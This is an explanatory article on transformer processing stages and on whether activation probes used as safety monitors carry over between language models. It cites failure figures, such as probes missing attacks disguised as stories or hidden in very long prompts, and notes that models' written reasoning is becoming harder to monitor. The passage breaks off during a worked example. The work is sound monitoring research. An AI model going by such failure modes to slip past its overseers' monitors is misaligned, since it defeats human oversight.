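# Do Transformer Families Share Processing Stages, and Can a Monitor Move Between Models?

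## What would it mean for two transformers to share processing stages?

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Researchers often find that neighbouring layers do a recognisable kind of work, and a run of such layers is called a stage. Companies train their models separately, at different sizes and on different data, so two models may not have the same stages or go through them in the same order. However, one hypothesis is that all of these models go through the same four stages.

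Several companies now attach small detectors to the internal state of their models to catch misuse or misbehaviour, and each detector fits one model. A company might be able to carry a detector over to its next model if separately built models work alike inside, but it probably has to build a new one if they only behave alike.

### From text to prediction

The models here are decoder-only transformers, so the computation at each point in a text can use only the text up to that point. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

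A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens: it gives each of them a weight and adds up a weighted mixture of what they hold. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their output to the residual stream and overwrite nothing. If x(l) stands for a token's vector after layer l, then

x(l) = x(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l),

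where a(l) is the output of the attention part and m(l) the output of the MLP. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size whenever one of the parts reads it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

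When a transformer reads "The capital of France is", the vector at the last token starts as the general entry for "is", which contains nothing about France. Attention brings in information from "capital" and "France", the MLPs work on the result, and by the end the vector should give "Paris" the highest score. An activation is the vector at any one layer and token.

### Why coordinate 500 has no counterpart

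A model family is a set of models from one developer with a common architecture and training recipe. Three mid-sized open models give an idea of how much families differ:

| Model | Layers | Width (numbers per vector) | Vocabulary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | about 128,000 | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | about 152,000 | up to 18 trillion tokens |
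| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | about 256,000 | 8 trillion tokens |

Normalisation differs too. Llama and Qwen normalise the input to each part of a layer, while Gemma 2 also normalises the output. The tokenizers also differ, so they may split the same sentence differently, and a token in one model may have no matching token in another.

Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B happen to have the same width, so both have a coordinate number 500. The two have nothing to do with each other. Training starts from random numbers, and a transformer's output does not depend on which axes its vectors use. Suppose someone rotates every vector that any part of the model writes into the residual stream, and builds the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it. Each part then receives exactly what it received before, and the predictions stay the same, yet practically every coordinate has changed. (Normalisation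 is no obstacle, since a rotation leaves a vector's length alone; any scale factors that the step applies to single coordinates can move into the next matrix.)

If a vector is (3, 1) and the next layer reads the first coordinate, the layer gets 3. A quarter turn changes the vector to (−1, 3), and a layer adjusted to read the second coordinate still gets 3. Even a company that trains the same design twice from different random starting values should therefore expect the two models to number their coordinates in unrelated ways. In practice the axes are not perfectly arbitrary, because common training algorithms adjust each number separately and trained models tend to have a few coordinates with abnormally large values. But there is no reason for those coordinates to be in the same positions in two families.

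A rotation is the most harmless difference two models could have. They may also differ in ways that no rotation undoes.

### Four separate claims

The claim that two models work the same way inside can mean at least four things. Shared content means the same information is present in both models' activations. Shared order means both models compute things in the same sequence, at comparable depths. Shared coordinates means a simple map, such as a rotation, converts one model's activations into the other's. Shared decision rules means a rule for classifying one model's activations stays correct when that map is used to transfer it to the other model.

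A toy example with four models shows how these can differ. Each model has two layers and a residual stream of two numbers. It computes whether a prompt is a request for instructions (q = 1 if so, −1 if not) and whether the prompt is about explosives (e = 1 if so, −1 if not).

| Toy model | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Refuses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (q, 0) | (q, e) | e = 1 |
| B | (0, e) | (q, e) | e = 1 |
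| C | (q, 0) | (q, q × e) | e = 1 |
| D | (0, q) | (−e, q) | q = 1 and e = 1 |

Models A and B compute the same two facts in a different order, so a detector for explosives that reads layer 1 would work on B and find nothing in A.

Models A and C both determine q first and e second, but they don't share coordinates. No linear map turns A's final vectors into C's, because C stores a product. The information about explosives is still in C, since multiplying its two numbers gives e. But a linear classifier cannot multiply them, so if all four kinds of prompt are equally common, it ranks prompts about explosives above the others no better than chance.

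Model D's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the two models match in content, order and, after correcting for the rotation, coordinates. Their decision rules still differ. When asked to comment on a news report about a quarry blast, A refuses and D answers. A monitor trained to predict refusals from A's activations would wrongly predict that D refuses this prompt, even if it were transferred using exactly the right rotation.

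The claims cannot be ordered so that each one implies the next. A and B have identical coordinates after layer 2 although they compute them differently, and A and C refuse exactly the same prompts although no linear map connects them. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence about how two models work internally. In real models, each claim holds only to a degree, which can vary with the layer and the inputs.

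Comparing the order of stages across models requires a common scale, usually relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B are all at 0.5. Raw layer numbers can mislead even within a family. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 in both the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The smaller model has 36 layers and the larger has 28, so layer 24 is at 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.86 in the larger. This difference doesn't matter in an experiment that compares each model with an altered copy of itself, but it would confuse a comparison between the two models.

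Comparing layers by relative depth also assumes that a model runs its layers once, from first to last. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The term usually refers to running the same layers several times, and a repeated layer has no single relative depth.

### Probes, monitors and their errors

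A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the baseline recipe: collect labelled examples, run them through the model, save the activations at one layer and fit a logistic regression. The result is a score

s = w · x + b,

where x is the activation, w a list of weights with one weight per coordinate, and b a constant. Training sets w and b so that harmful examples, say, score high and harmless ones low.

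The weights in the list w are tied to the coordinates of the model the probe was trained on. The 500th weight, for example, multiplies that model's coordinate 500. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, so it cannot run on Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe needs 4,096. It would run on Gemma 2 9B, which also has 3,584 coordinates, but its scores would be meaningless.

A prompt has many tokens, so a probe also needs a way to combine their scores. The simplest is to average them, but in a long document the harmless sentences then outweigh a dangerous one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead keep a running average in which each new token counts for half, and use the highest value it reaches.

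A monitor is a probe with a threshold, and it raises an alarm when a prompt scores above that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, four harmful prompts score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and five harmless prompts score 2, 0, −1, −2 and −3. The monitor catches three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also raises an alarm on one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. These two rates are its operating point.

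AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the probe's performance without a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, all except the one where a harmful prompt scores 1 and a harmless one scores 2, so the AUROC is 0.95.

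Now suppose a developer replaces the model and every score rises by 2. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.95. But at the old threshold of 1.5, the monitor catches all four harmful prompts and raises false alarms on two harmless ones, which doubles its false-positive rate to 40%. A probe can therefore keep the same AUROC after a change of model while the monitor built on it becomes unusable.

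Real monitors must work at far lower false-positive rates than this, because almost all traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), tests a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The threshold is set so that the system refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. AUROC barely reflects performance in this range. The region below a false-positive rate of 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the total, so a probe could catch nothing there and still score 0.999. Cunningham and colleagues call ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason and use a version that spaces false-positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%.

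*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest public error figures for a monitor of this kind. The Google DeepMind team trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

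Their results also show that a monitor can fail without a change of model. With the same model and threshold, a plain linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A fair test of whether a monitor can move between models therefore has to hold the inputs fixed.

### Monitors in service

Activation monitors are now used outside research. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's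 activations directly.

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because the model computes its activations anyway. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. Lindsey argues that reading activations also matters more as models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

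Meanwhile the models keep changing. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026), Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in August, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September. Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that between releases, developers also compress and fine-tune the models they serve while the monitor stays frozen.

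A linear probe takes little compute to train, so for some monitors a developer can largely rely on training a new one for each model. A request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it, so the old labels still apply. The developer has to recompute the activations, fit the probe, set the threshold and repeat the tests. Repeating the tests takes some effort (Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and tested it on nine kinds of data), but it is routine.

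Monitors of a model's own behaviour are harder to replace. To train a probe for false answers, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question from the version of ChatGPT whose activations they were reading, and had a language model mark them against an answer key. A new model gives different answers and gets different questions wrong, so its developer has to collect and label new examples. A monitor that could move from one model to the next would save the most work for rare behaviour such as deliberate deception, where there may be few real examples to collect.

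## Do different families go through the same stages in the same order?

A monitor reads one layer, so moving it to another model first requires finding the layer that does the same processing there. This would be easy if all families went through the same stages at the same relative depths. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes four universal stages.

The June 2025 revision of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* covers 16 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. All are small, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The revision's abstract calls the four stages a "framework", but "hypothesis", used in the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is the better word.

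| Stage | Work | Rough position |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a word or a first and last name | First few layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning from the context | Up to about the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidates for the next token, with many neurons contributing | From about the midpoint |
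| Residual sharpening | Lowers the scores of unlikely candidates | Last few layers |

Suppose a tokenizer splits "circumnavigate" into "circum", "navig" and "ate". The vector at "ate" starts as the general entry for that token, which in most texts has to do with eating. On this hypothesis, early layers add information from the other two pieces, middle layers connect the word with ships and voyages, later layers raise the scores of continuations such as "the", and the last layers lower the scores of continuations that don't fit.

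### Deleting and swapping layers

The hypothesis came from experiments in which Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers. They deleted a layer by setting everything it adds to the residual stream to zero, so each token's vector passes through unchanged. They swapped two layers by running layer l + 1 before layer l. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining, and compared each altered model with the intact one on text from a large public collection.

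The models still kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at picking the next token after most of these deletions and swaps. But deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model, spreading its predictions thinly over the whole vocabulary. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. The families responded differently to swapping the last two layers, which did similar damage to some of the Pythia models but left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

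In the middle, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. The residual stream offers a simple explanation. Let f and g be the functions that give what two neighbouring layers add. In the normal order, the stream ends up as

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)),

and in the swapped order as

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)).

If both additions are small compared with x, then f and g each receive nearly the same input whichever runs first, so both orders give roughly x + f(x) + g(x). But deleting the first layer removes f(x) from the sum.

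This argument applies to any layers that make small changes, whatever they compute, so robustness in the middle layers is weak evidence for stages. If neighbouring middle layers can be swapped with little harm to performance, there is also no reason to expect another company's model to have the same layer-by-layer order. Swapping neighbours cannot show whether a whole stage could move, because each layer moves only one place.

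Lad and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B more closely, measuring how much each component's output changed when they moved its layer and how much it resembled the output of its neighbours. Both models' behaviour changed about halfway through their layers, which the researchers interpret as the border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. In the second half, however, attention outputs became less similar to those of neighbouring layers in Pythia and more similar in GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL has more redundancy because it has twice as many layers.

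### Measurements along the stack

The damage experiments show where a model is fragile, so evidence that each depth does a particular kind of work has to come from other measurements, such as those of attention. A layer's attention part has several heads, each with its own set of weights on earlier tokens. Lad and colleagues measured how much weight the heads put on the few tokens just before the current one (the previous five in their summary graph). Heads in early layers are strongly biased toward nearby tokens, and this bias weakens with depth. One early head in Pythia 2.8B also linked the parts of a word that spanned several tokens. When the last four of 16 tokens formed a single word, the word's last token attended most to its first.

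*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives stronger support for this stage because it uses causal interventions, which place detokenization mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. A probe trained at an early layer could also distinguish split words that the model had put back together from those it had not, both for isolated words and for words inside sentences.

The main new test for feature engineering is a probe for word meaning. It takes the activations at a word such as "bank" in two sentences and classifies whether the word has the same meaning in both. In all five families, accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then declines. The signal is small, with accuracies roughly between 52% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Lad and colleagues also rely on earlier studies that found information about sentiment, truth and time in middle layers.

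The logit lens is a way to read a prediction from the middle of a model by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after some layer, as if that layer were the last. The prediction's entropy measures how widely its probability is spread across tokens. It is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and about 17 bits if all 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary are equally likely. Lad and colleagues found that entropy stays high through the early and middle layers, then declines steadily from around the midpoint. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, they also measured how much the intermediate predictions differ from the final one using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence falls over the same layers.

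But the lens can detect a prediction only if it is already in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix uses. If a model had the answer in another form, the lens would show uncertainty. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared the lens with linear probes trained separately at each layer, using the same school science questions. With the lens, larger models improved little until 40–60% of their depth. The probes did best between 25% and 75%, then got worse. A trained probe can learn a little of the task itself, so this doesn't prove that the models have already computed an answer by then. It does suggest that the fall in entropy partly reflects a change of format, from the one used in the middle layers to the one the output needs.

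The fourth measurement uses weights instead of activations. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. For most neurons, these effects are small and fairly symmetric. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a few tokens a lot and barely changes the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers a few a lot. Lad and colleagues identify both types using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has heavy tails, and skew, whose sign shows which tail is longer.

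In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint, and suppression neurons overtake them near the end. The peak share of these neurons in a layer varies widely between families, at roughly 3% in GPT-2, 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi. The method measures only a neuron's direct effect and leaves out anything it does through later layers, so it is bound to find less in the early layers, where most of a neuron's influence is indirect.

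To test sharpening more directly, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Doing this in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its final prediction, as expected if those layers sharpen it. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved some benchmark results.

### The Mix-Compress-Refine account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the same depth into three phases, based mostly on what happens to a single token. In many models, every text begins with a special marker token. Within a few layers, the marker's vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as before, which researchers call a massive activation. The vector stays very long through most of the layers, and near the end the other tokens' vectors grow until the lengths are comparable again.

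Two other changes come with it. Many heads start putting much of their attention on the marker, which makes it an attention sink. These heads read close to zero from the marker, so a head has little effect when it attends there. Matrix entropy also drops sharply, a change known as the compression valley.

Matrix entropy measures how many directions a set of vectors really uses. Stack the vectors of all tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and the share of the total squared length that lies along each, p₁, p₂ and so on, with the largest first. The entropy is

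H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Vectors spread evenly over eight directions have an entropy of 3 bits, and vectors that all lie on one line have an entropy of 0.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one huge vector forces this number down. Let M be the squared length of the marker's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first direction is by definition the one that captures the most squared length, so it must capture at least as much as the direction in which the marker's vector points. That direction captures all of M, plus any part of the other vectors that happens to lie along it. Therefore

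p₁ ≥ M / (M + R).

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the marker's vector has length 1,000, and each of the other 99 vectors has length 1. Then the marker's squared length, M, is 1,000,000, and the other squared lengths add up to R, which is 99. At least 99.99% of the total squared length therefore lies in one direction. The entropy is at most about 0.002 bits, compared with a maximum of about 6.6 bits for 100 vectors.

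The experiments fit the theorem closely. When the researchers stopped the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B from adding anything to the marker, the marker's vector stayed at an ordinary length. Entropy remained at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M the marker grows in several steps, so they had to intervene at several layers. In some exceptions, sinks survive after the compression has gone.

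However, "compression" is a misleading name for what the theorem establishes, because low entropy shows that one token has a very long vector, not that the model has condensed the text. In the example above, the entropy of the whole matrix would still be at most 0.002 bits if the other 99 vectors were all perpendicular to one another, as spread out as 99 vectors can be. Tasks such as sorting and retrieving texts by meaning give better evidence that the middle layers do something distinctive. On 32 of these tasks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best results between 25% and 75% of depth, 10–20% above those from early and late layers.

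Their account has been tested on a wider range of models than the four stages have. The main comparison uses 7,500 school maths problems and six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The pattern was very similar for code, ordinary prose and harder maths. It also appeared in Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, though the researchers tested these on only one problem.

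GPT OSS, from August 2025, is the only mixture-of-experts model in either study. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. Two tokens at the same depth may therefore undergo different computations, which makes it less clear that a layer does one kind of work. The marker still became very long in GPT OSS, but the attention sinks appeared and disappeared from layer to layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to the way the model alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend to a nearby window. They did not look at whether the experts divide the work by stage, and Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers only in models without experts.

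Even ordinary models reach the pattern in different ways. Most models lengthen the marker's vector, but in Gemma 7B all vectors are long from the start, and the model shortens the others.

### Where the two accounts disagree

| Relative depth | Four stages (approximate) | Mix-Compress-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Detokenization, then feature engineering | Mixing |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Feature engineering | Compression |
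| 0.5 to 0.85 | Prediction ensembling | Compression |
| 0.85 to 1 | Prediction ensembling, then residual sharpening | Refinement |

The clearest border in the four-stage account, at about the midpoint of the model, falls in the middle of the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also noticed a change there, with performance on text generation improving mostly in the later part of that phase. They didn't start a new phase because the long marker vector neither appears nor disappears at that depth. So the number of stages depends partly on what researchers measure. Lad and colleagues warn that their borders are approximate, that one layer may do the work of several stages, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

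Two seemingly conflicting descriptions of early attention can also both be true: Lad and colleagues call it local, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call it broad. For example, a head in a text of 100 tokens might put 40% of its weight on the five nearest tokens and spread the rest evenly over the other 95. Each nearby token would get much more weight than each distant one, yet the entropy of the head's weights would still be 88% of the maximum.

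Findings about the late layers are harder to reconcile. Lad and colleagues found that attention becomes less local with depth, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe late attention heads that focus sharply on the current or previous token. These heads are especially common in models that encode word order with rotary position embeddings, as Llama and Qwen do. Models without these embeddings return to broad mixing near the end. Architecture therefore changes what a late stage looks like, even among conventional language models.

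### Gated, looped and tabular models

The compression valley does not appear to be necessary for predicting text. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, Su (2026) trained small language models with gated attention, in which a learned gate multiplies each number in the attention output by a value between 0 and 1. The gate lets a head switch off without directing its attention to the first token, which received 26% of attention on average in the ordinary model and 0.9% in the gated one. The ordinary model went through all three phases, but the gated model had no clear valley and predicted text slightly better.

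This evidence comes from one independent researcher's preprint, on models of about 450 million parameters. Su also measured compression by counting the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, so the results aren't directly comparable with matrix entropy. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a language model can work without the valley.

Su's finding about the length of the phases matters more for moving a monitor. The final refinement phase took up about a third of the layers in the ordinary model, but about two thirds in designs that feed a copy of early information into every later layer. By this measure, a probe at relative depth 0.5 would sit before refinement in the ordinary model and well inside it in the other designs, even though the phases come in the same order.

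Looped models run the same layers several times, so they can be used to test whether the stages keep their order. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping after training. None showed consistent compression, but in most of them each pass through the loop resembled a complete run through a comparable ordinary model, with broad and narrow attention at similar points. Probes on the same kind of science questions did best in the middle of a pass, and predictions read through the logit lens improved towards the end of the pass. In Ouro, the early layers of each later pass undid part of the previous pass's prediction before building a new one.

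A looped model goes through the stages many times, and OpenAI's Astra may do this too if reports that it has recurrent depth are right. The layers inside the loop still have a recognisable order. Ouro and Parcae developed this order when trained from scratch, which supports the idea that training tends to produce this kind of arrangement.

But Blayney and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that all models share one arrangement of stages. Ouro's attention pattern closely resembles that of the Llama family. Parcae's resembles that of an unlooped model with the same architecture and differs from those of older language models. Huginn's doesn't match that of any ordinary model they compared, which they attribute to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream. So models with similar components have similar stages, and changing the components can change the stages.

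Models for tables differ even more from language models. They receive labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, repeated several of the language-model experiments on six of these models. They found a similar sequence of stages but had to rename most of the stages, and only two models showed a clear equivalent of prediction ensembling. The last layer mattered less than in language models, and swapping neighbouring layers did more harm.

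The first layer was critical in four of the six models. The two exceptions, TabICL and LimiX-2M, do more processing of the data before it reaches the main stack. This suggests that early layers are so important in the other models because the first layer usually has to convert the raw input into a form later layers can use.

Balef and colleagues also trained a separate decoder for each layer and found that good predictions were available early, well before the original decoder could read them. The logit lens has the same problem, which was easy to check in this setting. In a small experiment, a model that ran one layer six times performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. So at least for this task, a network can do without layers that specialise in different stages.

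In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied the 24 main layers of a newer tabular model, TabPFN-3, on 272 datasets. The model's activations spread over more directions in the early layers, stayed spread out through the middle and contracted only near the output. In the language models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, activations contracted in the middle layers, though here too the two studies used different measures.

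### How much of the sequence is there by construction

Some of the findings these studies share would hold for any working transformer. Only attention can bring in information from the rest of the text, so it must come before any computation that depends on context. The output of the last layer goes straight into the unembedding matrix, so it has to be in a form that gives the right token a high score. The logit lens must match the model's final prediction at the last layer, because both are computed the same way there.

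These constraints do little to determine when the changes happen. A network could do almost all of its context gathering in one layer, or leave every prediction undecided until the last layer. The gradual fall in entropy from around the midpoint in five families is therefore a real finding, and so is the rise and fall in how well probes can read meaning. The architecture doesn't require information to become harder for a linear probe to read after the middle.

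An untrained model would help separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. In a transformer with random weights that normalises the input to each layer, every layer adds a random vector of about the same length. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. If the embedding is comparatively short, layer 2 supplies about half of the squared length present at that depth, and layer 20 about a twentieth. Deleting layer 2 therefore changes the next layer's input far more than deleting layer 20 does, and the disturbance passes through more layers afterwards. An untrained model should thus also be more sensitive to damage near the start, even though it has learned nothing about language.

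An untrained model should lack other signatures. With random weights, a neuron's effects on the vocabulary are symmetric, so there would be almost no prediction or suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues did not run their tests on an untrained model, so we can't tell from their data how much of the damage at the first layer reflects learned detokenization.

For language models, the closest available evidence comes from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who examined saved copies of three Pythia models from different points in training. The very long marker vector, the attention sinks and the low entropy were absent at step 1 but present by about step 1,000 of 143,000, so they develop early in training. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the profile of a TabPFN-3 with random weights was qualitatively different from the trained model's. By contrast, most looped designs that feed the original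 input into every pass settle into a stable cycle even when randomly initialised, so a stable cycle alone isn't evidence of learning.

The stage labels are very coarse in the middle of a model, where Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini read a layer. Two models that compute the same facts in opposite orders, like toy models A and B, could both pass every test of the four stages. To find out whether real models differ this way, someone would have to choose a dozen such facts, record how deep each first becomes readable in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and a recent mixture-of-experts model, and check whether the rankings agree.

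## How is similarity between two models measured, and how can the score mislead?

Researchers more often compare two layers as a whole than test individual facts, which takes a labelled dataset and a probe for each fact. They run the same n inputs through both models and save one vector per input from each layer, usually the average over the input's tokens. The first model's vectors form a table X, with n rows and one column for each dimension of the vectors. The second model's vectors form a table Y, which also has n rows but usually a different number of columns. A similarity score reduces the two tables to one number, where 1 is a perfect match.

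The columns of the two tables don't correspond, so every score has to ignore some differences between the tables. The scores differ in which ones they ignore. In the formulas below, X and Y are centred, meaning each column's average has been subtracted from it.

### The main scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If m is the width of the narrower table, the score is the average correlation:

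CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m.

It is high when the same information is available to linear probes in both models, however strongly or weakly each model represents it.

CCA fails when a model is wider than the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 columns, a weighted sum of the columns can generally reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers exactly, so CCA finds perfect correlations whatever the models compute. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that every score with CCA's invariance to linear maps has this problem. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces it by first keeping only each table's directions of greatest variance, for example enough to retain 99% of the total, and then applying CCA.

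Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares pairs of inputs instead of columns. Let K be the n × n table of inner products between the rows of X, so that Kᵢⱼ is large when the first model gives inputs i and j long vectors in similar directions. Let L be the same table for Y. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all i and j. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA is high when the pairs that are alike in one model are also alike in the other.

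Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from a different random start. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the layer scored as most similar in another copy was at the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA, at most 15.1% with SVCCA and at most 10.6% with plain CCA. But all the scores did reasonably well on transformers, so the result is weaker evidence for preferring CKA on language models.

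CKA can also be high even when a monitor would not transfer between two models. Kornblith and colleagues show that it works like CCA, but gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose two models share one direction, and each also has a private direction with 1% as much variance. CKA is then 0.9999, while CCA is 0.5. A probe that reads the private direction in one model would fail in the other, which has no matching direction.

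Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses only the order of the dissimilarities. For each model, it computes a dissimilarity between every two inputs, usually one minus the correlation between their vectors. The score is the correlation between the two models' rankings of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

RSA = corr(rank of Dᵢⱼ in X, rank of Dᵢⱼ in Y), for all i < j.

It is high when both models put the pairs in roughly the same order, from most alike to least alike.

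Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of vectors remain after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by the size of Y and subtracting from 1 turns the distance into a similarity. This score comes closest to testing for shared coordinates, but in this form it requires models of equal width. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) contains a proof that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity once both tables have the same overall scale.

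Mutual k-NN ignores everything except who is near whom. For each input i, it takes the k nearest neighbours N(i) in each model and counts how many appear in both lists:

mutual k-NN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) used this score to argue that capable models are converging. The paper preferred it to CKA partly on the grounds that two models have little need to agree on exactly how different unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

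| Change to one model's activations | Scores that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them | All of them, if RSA uses ordinary distances |
| Multiply them all by the same number | All except unscaled Procrustes |
| Stretch some directions more than others | CCA only |
| Move groups of inputs without changing any input's neighbours | Mutual k-NN only |

RSA needs the condition in the first row because correlating two vectors involves subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates, and a rotation changes that mean.

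### Two scores, opposite answers

Suppose three very small models, P, Q and R, each turn a text into a single number. The eight texts are a question and a statement about each of four topics.

| Text | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, question | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Soup, statement | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Bread, question | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| Bread, statement | 11 | 31 | 9 |
| Tennis, question | 20 | 0 | 23 |
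| Tennis, statement | 21 | 1 | 28 |
| Football, question | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Football, statement | 31 | 21 | 29 |

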